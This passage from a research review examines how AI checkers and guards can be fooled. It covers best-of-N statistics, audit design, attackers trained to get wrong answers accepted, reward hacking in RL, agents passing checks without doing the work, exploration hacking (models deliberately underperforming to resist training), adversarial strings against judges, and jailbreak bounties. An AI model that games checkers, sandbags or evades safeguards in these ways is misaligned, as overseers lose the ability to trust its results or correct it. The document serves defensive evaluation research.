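*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains these differences with the checker's ROC curve, which plots the true-acceptance rate *t* against the false-acceptance rate *f* for every possible passing score. Raising the passing score moves the checker along the curve from near the top right, where it accepts nearly everything, to near the origin, where it accepts almost nothing.

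The resampling formula applies at every point on the curve. If both rates shrink to zero as the passing score rises, the accuracy of the accepted answers comes to depend only on the ratio of *t* to *f*, which is the slope of the curve at the origin. With slope *k*, accuracy approaches

*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

For a model that is right 10% of the time, a slope of 9 gives a limit of 50%, and a slope of 81 gives 90%. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-*N* selection approaches the same limit as *N* grows.

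For a model of given accuracy, the gain from a second candidate depends only on the area under the whole ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. The flawed checker in the example has an area of 0.998 out of a possible 1, so with two candidates it does almost as well as a perfect checker. But its highest-scoring answers are all wrong, so the curve's slope at the origin is zero and accuracy falls towards zero as the number of candidates grows.

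The general formula for the accuracy of best-of-*N* selection is

1 − (1 − *p*)*N* ∫₀¹ ψ(*f*)^(*N*−1) d*f*,

where ψ(*f*) is the share of all candidates that score below the passing score with false-acceptance rate *f*. Raising ψ to a high power makes it negligible except where it is close to 1, near the origin. This is why the low-scoring part of the curve matters less and less as the search widens.

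Dorner and colleagues use this to prove that small-budget results don't determine large-budget ones. For any checker whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of candidates *n*, other checkers can match its results as closely as desired up to *n* candidates, after which the accuracy of one falls towards 0% and that of another rises towards 100%.

If a developer could show that a higher score from the checker always means an answer is at least as likely to be right, adding candidates couldn't reduce accuracy. The ROC curve would then be concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. But the developer still couldn't tell from early results how much the extra candidates would help.

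The effect also appears in practice. On one school maths question, several AI checkers gave almost identical results with up to three candidates and then diverged. Across all the questions, a small and a large checker from the same family performed equally well at low budgets, but their performance diverged at higher ones. Dorner and colleagues could predict accuracy on individual questions well after estimating the ROC curve from 1,000 scored answers whose correctness they knew.

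### How much small audits leave open

Fitas (2026), in *The geometry of AI validation*, calculated exactly how much uncertainty remains after a developer measures average accuracy at every width from 1 to *m*. Let *r*(*u*) be the chance that a candidate at score percentile *u* is right, with *u* running from 0 to 1. The accuracy of best-of-*n* selection is then

θ*ₙ* = ∫₀¹ *n* *u*^(*n*−1) *r*(*u*) d*u*.

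The factor *n* *u*^(*n*−1) describes where the highest of *n* scores is likely to fall, so each measured width gives one weighted average of *r*. Many different curves can have the same few averages. For example, if a developer knows only that single answers are right half the time, best-of-2 accuracy could be anywhere from 25%, if the checker ranks every wrong answer above every right one, to 75%, if it does the reverse.

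In general, the largest possible gap between two best-of-*N* accuracies that agree at every width up to *m* is

*B* = 1 + 2 Σ (*i* = 1 to *m*) (−1)^*i* cos^(2*N*)(*i*π / (2(*m* + 1))).

If accuracy is exactly 50% at every width from 1 to 8, best-of-100 accuracy could still be anywhere between about 5% and 95%. Measuring 50% at every width up to 20 narrows the range to between 47% and 53%. The size of the range depends mainly on *m*²/*N*, where *m* is the largest width measured and *N* is the width being predicted, so the same precision for best-of-10,000 would require measuring widths up to about 200.

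Fitas also tried this on real data from CodeRM, a public collection in which two models each wrote 100 programs for each of 164 HumanEval tasks. Each program's score was the share of 100 AI-written tests that it passed, and separate tests determined whether it was correct. For the smaller model, the average accuracies at widths 1 to 8 were compatible with a best-of-100 accuracy from 0.186 to 0.992, and the actual figure was 0.715. For the larger model, the range was 0.305 to 0.996 and the actual figure was 0.788.

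Fitas constructed the curves at the ends of these ranges to show that they are possible, and doesn't suggest they are typical. Measuring up to width 20 narrows the smaller model's range to 0.690–0.737 if the 164-task averages are treated as exact. When Fitas allowed for the uncertainty from having only 164 tasks, the range widened to 0.102–0.999. The extra widths therefore help only if the developer can measure every average with extreme precision.

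If *r* rises smoothly with the score, as one might expect of real checkers, the remaining gap is much smaller and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*m*², though it doesn't disappear. The CodeRM results give some reason to doubt this assumption for individual tasks. Going from one candidate to 100 raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 54% to 72%, but accuracy fell by more than one percentage point on ten tasks, including one where it fell by 72 points. If higher scores had always meant better programs, accuracy couldn't have fallen on any task.

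The same thing happened in a set of 127 school maths problems, where each final answer was scored by how often the model gave it. Average accuracy for the smaller of two models rose from 77% to 88% as the width grew to 4,096, but accuracy fell on 14 problems, by 48 points on one of them. Someone whose task is among those 14 gets less reliable answers even though the average improved.

### An audit that covers every width

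The missing information is in the individual candidates. If developers keep each candidate's score rank and find out whether selected candidates are right, they can estimate accuracy at all widths up to *N* from one audit. Fitas proves that the smallest achievable mean squared error, at the worst width and for the worst possible curve, is proportional to

(1 + log *N*)/*T* + *N*/*M*,

up to constant factors and a maximum, where *T* is the expected number of truth labels and *M* the expected number of candidates. For a fixed precision, labels must grow with log *N* and candidates with *N*.

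Best-of-*N* depends heavily on the highest-scoring 1/*N* of candidates, and an auditor needs about *N* random candidates to see even one of them. The number of labels can grow more slowly because the auditor can choose which candidates to label. Best-of-10, best-of-100 and best-of-1,000 depend on successively smaller regions at the top, and each region needs its own labels, but the number of regions grows only with log *N*. An auditor can't avoid either requirement, even by using each result to decide what to label next.

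Fitas's design labels candidates at percentile *u* at a rate proportional to the largest value of *n* *u*^(*n*−1) across all widths *n* up to *N*. It then corrects for oversampling the high percentiles, much as importance sampling does. The table applies the formulas to an audit whose typical error should be at most five percentage points at every width, whatever the shape of the curve.

| Largest width | Labels if chosen at random | Labels with Fitas's design | Candidates with Fitas's design |
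|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,025 | about 270 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 50,025 | about 350 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 500,025 | about 440 | 1,000,000 |

This saves a lot when a label requires an expert's time and a candidate costs a fraction of a cent. It helps less when each candidate is a long run by a coding agent.

Fitas tested the design on 82 CodeRM tasks by repeatedly drawing 500 labels from the existing data. For the smaller model, the largest error at any width up to 100 stayed below 6.0 percentage points in 95% of the draws, compared with 14.3 points for random labelling. For the larger model, the figures were 4.8 and 7.9 points. Simpler designs that concentrated on high scores achieved much of the improvement. These results come from one fixed collection, so they don't show how accurate the audit would be on new tasks or with a new model.

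The design assumes that the auditor knows the distribution of scores. Learning it requires scoring many candidates but not labelling them. An auditor who doesn't know the distribution can instead generate candidates one at a time and label each one that beats all earlier scores. A run of 100 candidates needs only about five labels on average, because new high scores become rarer as the run goes on. But the estimates are less precise. With 100 such runs, the band guaranteed to contain the whole accuracy curve with 95% confidence was about 41 percentage points wide.

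### When candidates aren't independent

All these formulas assume that the candidates for a task are independent draws from the same source and that the checker scores them the same way throughout. Near-duplicates violate the independence assumption. If a model keeps writing versions of the same program, 100 candidates may offer only a few distinct chances to be right or to fool the checker. Iyengar warns that this could bias forecasts, especially for large *N*.

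Feedback is a more serious problem because it can make a search much more powerful without adding candidates. Many agents revise their best candidate after seeing its score instead of starting again. Like multilevel splitting, this can reach outcomes that independent sampling would almost never produce. An audit for best-of-10,000 sampling therefore wouldn't cover an agent that makes 10,000 successive revisions.

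Some systems score unfinished answers with the checker and use the scores to decide how to continue. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, point out that seemingly harmless errors can then build up into catastrophic failures. If the checker chooses the next part of an answer 20 times, it has 20 chances to choose something it scores too highly, and each choice affects what the model writes next.

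An auditor could extend Fitas's method to guided search by treating each complete search as one candidate, if the developer runs many searches independently and chooses among their final answers. Each candidate would then take much more compute, and the audit would apply only to that search procedure and model, not to a model later trained against the checker.

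## Attackers trained or prompted to fool the checker

A trained attacker is a model that developers train, or simply prompt, to get wrong outputs accepted by a checker, as a stand-in for real attackers. Training can find outputs that sampling and selection miss, because those methods find only outputs that a model already produces reasonably often. If a developer rewards the model whenever the checker accepts one of its wrong answers, the model produces more answers like that one, and its later attempts build on them.

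### The basic experiment

The developer freezes the checker and collects tasks with known answers. The attacker writes several answers to each task, the checker accepts or rejects each one, and the developer uses the known answers to identify the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker to produce more of the wrong answers that the checker accepts. The developer periodically measures the false-acceptance rate on fresh tasks and plots it against training effort, such as the number of training steps.

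As with any tested attacker, the highest point on this curve gives a lower bound on the soundness error. The amount of training needed to reach that point also matters, because a checker that takes ten times as much training to fool offers more protection, even if the attacker eventually succeeds. A curve that stays near zero is harder to interpret, because the attacker may never have tried an attack that would have worked.

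A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a share *q* of the attacker's outputs use a trick that raises the chance of acceptance by Δ. Under the most basic form of reinforcement learning, *q* at first grows in proportion to *q*²Δ, so the time before the trick becomes common is roughly proportional to 1/(*q*Δ). A trick that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to spread. A rare enough trick may never spread, because the attacker may never produce it. An attacker that writes 100,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never using a trick that appears once in a million answers.

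Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept wrong answers that contained a trigger word. How much accuracy the model lost depended on how often it initially used the word and how much reward it gained from using it. With the trigger "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. With "Certainly", it levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

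The experiment also needs a source of ground truth that the attacker can't fool. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models trained against AI judges also came to fool the separate "gold" judge that was supposed to supply the truth. A developer relying on such a judge would record some wrong answers as right and miss the checker's false acceptances of them.

### The sneaky prover

Kirchner and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment with language models in 2024, using school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family. They trained one prover to play two roles. It was rewarded in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from the provers so far, then trained a new prover against it.

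Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to succeed. This could have been because the two roles shared weights, so Kirchner and colleagues trained fresh attackers in only the sneaky role, using three reward formulas. One prioritized being convincing over being wrong, another did the reverse, and the third rewarded the verifier's score whether or not the solution was right.

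Two of these attackers could still beat a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's training compute until round 4 (rounds are numbered from 0). None could beat a verifier ten times larger after round 0, at least within 8,000 training steps.

This is only limited reassurance, because the standard for success was high. For two of the attackers, 95% of the solutions had to be wrong, and the wrong ones had to score as highly on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. An attacker that fooled the verifier on one problem in ten would probably have counted as a failure. The researchers also stopped training at 8,000 steps, so the result shows only that these attackers need more training than that to meet the standard.

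The choice of reward also affected the verifier's training. When Kirchner and colleagues used the reward formula that prioritized being wrong throughout the process, the number of steps needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3 instead of rising. They suspect that the sneaky and helpful solutions came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes. A verifier trained this way might reject everything from its own attacker but still accept another attacker's solutions.

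Kirchner and colleagues call their tests "far from complete". They say a fuller evaluation would include common attacks from other research, both with and without access to the verifier's weights.

Later work on AI judges shows how much a new attack can change the result. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for short strings that make a judge output "yes" when they replace the whole response. The search tries combinations of words that the judge model would be likely to generate next. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, more than 90% of questions had at least one string in the collection that worked. Some collections were large, with 936 strings in one case, and the median string on its own worked on about 30% of questions.

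Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a specialised judge, Omni-Judge, to reject such strings. Its false-acceptance rate fell from 99.1% to 0.0% on the training strings, which came from the same model family, but went from 30.4% to 32.3% on strings found with other model families. A developer who retested with only the training strings would have missed that the judge was no safer against the others. Balancing the training across nine kinds of string lowered the rate on strings from other families to 10.0%, and the rate on 3,954 strings from a new search was 12.3%.

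### Weak attackers preparing checkers for strong ones

Developers can attack a checker only with the models they have, but they may later use it to judge stronger ones. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a weaker model can match a stronger one if it gets more attempts and better information. The checkers are programs that decide whether an AI agent has completed a computing task, such as repairing software or configuring a server.

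They first measured how common the problem was. They prompted three leading models to pass the checks on 1,860 tasks without doing the work and without seeing the checkers' code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they succeeded on 47 of 89.

The repair process first moves the checker into a separate computing environment and passes it only the files it is supposed to judge. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna in most of the experiments, then tries to get full marks without completing the task. It can read the checker's code but can't change it. When it succeeds, the same model in another role proposes a repair. The repair takes effect only if a reviewing model approves it, known honest solutions still pass, and a new solver can still complete the task without hints. The attacker then attacks the repaired version. The loop runs for up to 15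 rounds, with up to three attack attempts in each.

Zeng and colleagues then gave stronger models three attempts at each of 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The table shows the share of attempts in which an AI judge confirmed that Claude Opus 5 succeeded.

| What Opus 5 could see | Original checkers | After isolation | After isolation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| The task and published attack patterns | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
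| The task and the checker's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Published attack patterns helped Opus 5 against the original checkers but made it less successful against the repaired ones, perhaps because it used its attempts on methods that no longer worked. A developer who tested only known attacks would have measured 5.2% and missed both larger figures.

Access to the code mattered even more on 53 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing faster programs for graphics processors. Without the code, Opus 5 never succeeded against the repaired checkers. If each task counts as one observation, this gives a 95% upper bound of about 5.5% on the share of such tasks that it could break in three attempts. With the code, it succeeded in 81.1% of attempts and broke 88.7% of the tasks. The bound may be correct for an attacker without the code, but it is almost useless for estimating how often an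 attacker with the code would succeed.

The repairs also protected some tasks much better than others. If every repaired Terminal Bench task had the same 63.1% chance of being broken on each attempt, an attacker with the code would have broken about 95% of them in three attempts. Opus 5 broke 71.6%. It succeeded in 88% of its attempts on those tasks, so many of them were almost as easy to break as before the repairs.

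Zeng and colleagues report that Opus 5 initially broke 295 tasks across three benchmarks without the code, and that 201 of these survived three attempts after the repairs. But three failures are weak evidence about any single task, because an attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt would fail three in a row about a third of the time.

#### When the weak attacker gives up

The loop usually ends when three attacks in a row fail on a checker that it has already repaired, or when it uses up its 15 rounds. Only the tasks where the attacks failed can show how well a weak attacker's failure predicts a stronger attacker's failure. On a task that used up its rounds, the weak attacker may still have been succeeding at the end, so a stronger model's success would not be surprising.

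Zeng and colleagues' results combine these tasks, so they don't show how often a stronger model could break a checker after the weak one had given up. With the code, Opus 5 broke all but 28.4% of the Terminal Bench tasks, so if the weak attacker had given up on half of the tasks, Opus 5 must have broken at least 43% of that half.

In two of the tasks that the paper describes in detail, the weak attacker gave up after several successful repairs. Opus 5 later broke one of the two checkers but failed in all three attempts on the other. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat the loop's "robust" label as a record of where the search stopped, not as a security guarantee.

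#### What helped the weak attacker

Access to the code made the weak attacker far more useful. When Zeng and colleagues withheld it during repair, Opus 5 with the code still succeeded in 91.2% of attempts at the end, compared with 63.1% for the full method. In the version without access, more rounds barely helped after the fifth. Opus 5's success rate without the code fell from 30.1% to 24.2% in the first five rounds and was 25.8% after 15. The weak attacker had stopped contributing much, although the checkers still had many flaws.

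With the code, more rounds kept helping, but by less and less. Opus 5's success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, then to 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after 15. Collecting up to 15 successful attacks and then repairing the checker once, with the same safeguards for honest solutions, left the rate at 83.3%. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the single repair used much less computation.

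The full process cost about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task and did little harm to completeness. Opus 5's honest solve rate fell from 93.1% to 91.2%. Without the safeguards, it fell to 71.2%, while attacks with the code succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. That defence appeared stronger partly because the checker rejected more honest solutions as well as more attacks.

These rates may not apply to other tasks because Zeng and colleagues chose Terminal Bench tasks that Luna could both solve and attack. They also used one of the three strong attackers, GPT-5.6-Sol, to judge which attacks had succeeded, so any systematic mistakes it makes would affect all the results.

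### Reinforcement learning as an unintended attacker

A model can learn to fool the checker during training without anyone intending it, because its reward depends on the checker's verdict rather than the truth. For example, in a training run that collapsed, Zhao and colleagues found that responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar surprise at Meta, where researchers were training an agent on simulated smartphone tasks with a checker that used an AI judge for some of its decisions. The agent learned to send messages that the judge accepted even though they contained no useful information. Adding a check on the style of the messages stopped this. In a separate test on 450 hand-labelled runs by various models, 99% of the runs that the checker accepted were correct. The paper doesn't say whether that test used the original or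 the repaired checker. Either way, the 99% figure describes ordinary agents and can't show what ways of fooling the checker a model will find when it trains against it.

Whether training finds a flaw can depend on luck. Li and colleagues ran the same training with ten random seeds on each of two maths datasets. With an ordinary judge, five runs collapsed on one dataset and three on the other. According to Gupta and Joshi, most of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty, and the model settled on them within about 170 steps.

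A developer who ran the first of these experiments only once would have had an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the true rate of collapse is 30%, as the second dataset suggests, a developer would need nine runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on their strings, none of 20 runs collapsed. The 95% upper bound on the collapse rate is therefore about 14% for that model and those datasets. The judge still made mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that wrongly accepted outputs fell from an average of 655 to 42 over ten runs, and that strings from a new search still fooled the hardened judges at rates from 8.75% to 31%.

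An attacker that fails early may succeed later. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Wu and Tang in which the model could alter the program that graded it. Its first attempts to cheat failed and it backed off, but later attempts succeeded. This happened most readily when honest solutions earned little reward. A developer who stopped testing while the model was backing off would have recorded no successful cheating.

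#### Leaky tests that did little harm

Training against a flawed checker doesn't always make things worse. Zhang trained the same small coding model on 250 Python problems in two ways, rewarding it either for passing the original tests or for passing a much larger set of extra tests. Zhang registered the main comparison before running it, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

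After 400 training steps with each of five seeds, the original tests had given 8.37 percentage points more reward, but the model trained on them was only 0.20 points less accurate on new problems. The 95% upper bound on the accuracy difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang set in advance. Two other small models also stayed within the margin.

The model seems to have kept making its existing mistakes rather than learned new ones. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and it did not grow in a follow-up run to 800 steps. On most of the problems where false acceptances persisted, some of the untrained models' passing programs already produced the same wrong outputs.

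The training method helps explain this. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A wrong program that passes scores the same as a right one, so the reward doesn't favour wrong programs. All the reinforcement went to wrong programs only when every passing program in a group was wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed.

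Another likely reason is that each wrong program was useful on only one problem. In Zhao and colleagues' run, the model could reuse one short response on almost every problem, and that response was much easier to produce than a real solution.

Zhang's model was therefore a much weaker attacker than the sneaky prover, which earned reward specifically for wrong solutions. The result is good evidence that these tests were adequate for training models of about a billion parameters for a few hundred steps, but it isn't evidence that they would withstand an attacker looking for wrong programs that pass.

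### Why an attacker can fail against an unsound checker

If a trained attacker never gets a wrong output accepted, the checker may be sound against attackers of that kind. The attack may also have failed for reasons that have little to do with the checker. A developer can test for several of these reasons.

An attacker may fail to fool the checker because its training was too short, used a poor reward formula or had an unlucky seed. The developer can train for longer, repeat the run with more seeds and try other formulas, as Kirchner and colleagues did. If one of these changes produces a success, the training caused the earlier failure. A more direct test is to plant a flaw in a copy of the checker and see whether the attacker finds it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training never exploited two of eight biases planted in an AI judge.

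An attacker may keep trying variations on a few ideas. Counting its distinct approaches can reveal this, and so can starting from different model families. Khalifa and colleagues, whose experiments Gupta and Joshi summarise, first trained six models on data in which 1.2% of examples contained cheating. Two models, both from the Qwen family, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, whereas Llama-3.1-8B hardly did. A null result from Llama alone would have been misleading. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 used a Qwen model, so the wider literature does little to guard against this problem.

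The developer can also show the attacker a successful attack on a similar checker. If the attacker then succeeds, it failed earlier because it hadn't found the idea.

The test for **too little access** is to repeat the attack with the checker's code, weights or detailed scores. Zeng and colleagues' figures show how large the difference can be. In another example, from Li and colleagues, strings found with other models almost never fooled a judge called general-verifier on a set of competition maths problems, but strings that imitated the formatting of chat messages fooled it on 32% of them. If the success rate jumps when the attacker has more information, the original null result depended on keeping that information secret, and the developer has to decide whether it will stay secret.

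Giving an attacker more access to the checker doesn't remove the need to try other search methods. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge of reasoning steps that withstood attacks using its gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the score. A model trained by reinforcement learning still learned to exploit it.

Small differences in setup may also affect the results. Zhao and colleagues found that "Thought process:" fooled Omni-Judge on 54.1% of questions in a mixed-subject dataset. Li and colleagues used the same ten responses as Zhao and colleagues on what appears to be the same dataset, but measured only 0.34% for all ten together. A different prompt format could explain the gap. An attacker who uses the wrong format may be attacking a setup that the developer will never deploy.

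#### Attackers that hold back

A capable model might also deliberately avoid finding flaws. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studies models that strategically change what they try during reinforcement learning to influence the result. This can work because reinforcement learning depends on what the model tries. Under GRPO, if a model gives the same answer every time, all the answers in a group earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group.

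Under their definition, the model must be able to produce the outputs that the developer wants training to find, but must almost never do so. Evidence of that ability could come from a similar prompt that draws out the behaviour, or from a slightly altered copy of the model that shows it.

Jang and colleagues fine-tuned models to underperform deliberately on chosen biosecurity or AI research tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the hidden skill. The models resisted this training while still performing well on related tasks. In earlier experiments by other researchers, reinforcement learning had mostly recovered hidden skills, but those models had learned to imitate a weaker model rather than follow a strategy for underperforming.

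Jang and colleagues fine-tuned this resistance into the models, so the experiments show that it is possible, but not that it arises naturally. They also tested leading models without this fine-tuning. Given enough information about their training, some of these models reasoned explicitly about limiting what they explored. They did so more often when they picked up the information from their surroundings than when the prompt gave it to them. Jang and colleagues conclude that these models can already work out such strategies but rarely act on them consistently.

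In the most extreme case, an attacker that deliberately holds back would produce a flat reward curve, just as an honest attacker would against a sound checker. In a milder case, reward rises but levels off below what the model could achieve. The attacker might reveal a few minor flaws without exploiting the serious ones, and a developer could mistake this for a thorough test.

Monitors detected the behaviour in the deliberately trained models, whether they read the models' reasoning or saw only their actions. Adding random noise to the weights also revealed it, and fine-tuning on ordinary example solutions quickly restored the hidden skills. A developer could adapt this to checkers by fine-tuning the attacker on successful attacks against other checkers, then running the search again. A sharp improvement would suggest that the attacker had been holding back, although it could also mean that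 it had learned something new from the examples. Jang and colleagues didn't test attacks on checkers, and they claim only that simple forms of exploration hacking are detectable.

### Do stronger attackers succeed more often?

Stronger attackers usually fool checkers more often, but the available comparisons are too few and too irregular to show reliably how the success rate changes with attacker strength. When Rajan switched to a stronger attacker, the share of tasks beaten more than doubled. Zeng and colleagues tested three attackers on the same repaired checkers, including those for SETA, a collection of automatically generated computing tasks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

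| Tasks and access | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench, without the code | 12.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Terminal Bench, with the code | 63.1% | 49.3% | 40.2% |
| KernelBench, without the code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| KernelBench, with the code | 81.1% | 62.9% | 44.0% |
| SETA, without the code | 35.1% | 20.2% | 27.5% |
| SETA, with the code | 74.2% | 66.2% | 71.8% |

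Opus 5 did best in five of the six rows, but the order of the other two models varied between rows. Skill at the tasks doesn't explain these differences, since GPT-5.6-Sol solved more of the SETA tasks honestly than Gemini 3.1 Pro did but was less successful at attacking them. In every comparison, access to the code made a bigger difference than the choice of attacker.

A more capable checker is not always harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues found larger verifiers harder to beat, but a verifier the same size as the prover did not become more robust over successive rounds. They suggest that a prover may more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, although poorly chosen training settings could also explain this. Zhao and colleagues found that their short responses often fooled larger judges more easily than medium-sized ones.

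None of these studies fits a curve relating an attacker's capability to its success rate, so none supports a forecast for a model stronger than those tested. Many curves could fit two or three data points, and a success rate of zero provides no trend to extrapolate.

A developer with several generations of models could at least test such forecasts. The developer would use only the older models' results to predict how often the newest one will succeed, then run the attack and compare. If past predictions have been ten percentage points too low, the developer has little reason to trust a forecast about a future model to be more accurate than that.

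## Human red teams, bounties and attacks seen after release

AI models trained as attackers mostly build on tricks they already produce now and then. People can bring in new ideas, study a particular checker, and change tactics when it blocks them. Developers therefore hire people to attack their checkers (a red team) or offer the public money for successful attacks (a bounty). After release, they can also learn from the attacks that users attempt.

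### What people add to automated search

In most of computer security, people think of the best attacks and use software to help carry them out. Image classifiers were an exception, because simple algorithms could find harmful changes to an image far better than any person. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that language models are closer to the usual case, because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. At the time, automated attacks were slow and expensive, and experts routinely outdid them. Nasr and colleagues also found that defences that looked strong against fixed attacks often failed against attackers who adapted to them. More than 500 people took part in their online contest, and together they succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

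Automated attackers have improved since then. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used an uncensored open-weight model to attack three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. It drew hundreds of harmful answers from each without help from a human expert. People may have less of an advantage over automated attackers than they did in 2025, but a person still had to choose the kinds of attack Franco's software used.

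### Large campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Most of these campaigns look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on all or most forbidden requests, so it is much more useful to an attacker than one that works on a single request.

Anthropic ran the first two campaigns in the table against the first generation of the guard that Cunningham and colleagues later improved. The other two campaigns tested safeguards meant to prevent help with cyberattacks. They were parts of a bounty that Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan ran before the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the bounty.

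| Campaign | Effort | Main definition of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | One approach that draws detailed answers to ten questions | None |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One approach that draws detailed answers to eight questions | One |
| Fable 5 bounty, public part | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Getting the model to complete a cyberattack task | Two tasks, no universal jailbreak |
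| Fable 5 bounty, private part | 2,000 submissions | The same | None |

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days of the week-long public demonstration, so a contest that ended then would have produced a null result. Four participants got through all eight in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

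The different outcomes of the first two campaigns don't show that the guard was weaker in the second. If people need 3,700 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, they will find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time.

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that red-teamers had made 198,000 attempts on the improved guard over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. This is also limited evidence that the guard had become harder to fool. At the older guard's rate of one serious vulnerability per 53,000 queries, 198,000 independent attempts would still find one or none about 12% of the time. Attempts by the same person are usually related, which further weakens the evidence.

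In the Fable 5 bounty, participants could write the model's general instructions and use other software, including other AI models. But they couldn't automate their attacks through a programming interface or return to an earlier point in the conversation after the guard blocked them. Most of them attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, whose safeguards were very similar but not identical. Anthropic lists all of these as reasons for caution.

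Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back after a block, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks. That is far higher than the bounty's two successes in 100,000 attempts, but the 5% is a share of tasks, each of which allowed up to 400 turns, while the bounty figure counts individual attempts.

### Why variety can matter more than volume

A failed attempt is evidence mainly about similar attacks. A campaign's coverage, the range of attack ideas it has properly tried, can be narrow even after a huge number of attempts. The participants in the public Fable 5 bounty made an attempt about every 36 seconds on average, too little time to think of a new idea for each one.

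Suppose 5% of all attack ideas would work against a guard, and that each idea either always works or never does. A thousand attempts with one randomly chosen idea have a 5% chance of breaking the guard, while ten attempts with ten different ideas have a 40% chance.

An attack campaign needs to try a variety of ideas, and try each one several times, because even a good idea often fails at first. Suppose 5% of ideas are good, and a good idea works on one attempt in five. Ten ideas tried once each then have about a 10% chance of success, and ten ideas tried ten times each have a 37% chance. A thousand attempts with one idea have only a 5% chance. If a good idea works only once in 1,000 attempts, ten ideas tried once each have almost no chance, while a thousand attempts with one idea have about a 3% chance.

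In Franco's results, six fixed ways of disguising each of 7,826 requests made 46,956 attempts in all. These produced only 17 harmful answers from Fable 5, while an adaptive search succeeded on 393 of the same requests. A developer who had tried only the disguises would have seen an almost perfect result on a very large test, but would have missed nearly all of the requests that an adaptive attacker could get answered.

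Coverage can also go out of date when a developer changes the model. A simple attack that rewords each request once, without any feedback, worked on 33 requests against Fable 5 but on 597 against its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacker model in the second test, which may explain part of the increase. A developer who dropped this attack after the first test because it rarely worked would still have missed the increase.

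Organisers seldom report how many different ideas participants tried, partly because there is no agreed way to count them. Even a rough count would be more informative than the number of attempts alone, though it would leave out ideas that nobody in the campaign thought of.

### When two success rates can be compared

Developers often use attack success rates to argue that one guard is stronger than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that this comparison is sound only if both rates estimate comparable quantities. The tests need the same threat model, including the attackers' access and resources, and the same distribution of attacks. They also need the same definition of success, including how testers combine repeated attempts into one result, and an accurate way to measure it.

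In one published comparison, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. But the new attack drew 392 responses to each request and counted as successful if the most promising one was harmful, while the older attack drew only one. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful response on each try, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered harmful requests to an old model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, and 83% of the requests drew at least one response judged harmful. The best of 17 specialised attacks in another study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

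Two invented campaigns illustrate how large these effects can be. Developer A invites volunteers to attack its guard through a chat page. Half of the questions are borderline and half are clearly dangerous, and any useful detail counts as a success. The volunteers succeed in 2% of attempts. Developer B hires experts and gives them 100 attempts at each question. All of the questions are clearly dangerous, and only a complete answer counts as a success. The experts succeed on 39% of the questions.

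The two guards could be identical, even though Guard A seems about 20 times safer. The table starts with A's campaign and changes one condition at a time until the conditions match B's.

| Change to A's campaign | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% of attempts |
| Use only the clearly dangerous questions | 0.2% of attempts |
| Count only complete answers | 0.1% of attempts |
| Allow 100 attempts per question | 9.5% of questions |
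| Replace the volunteers with experts | 39% of questions |

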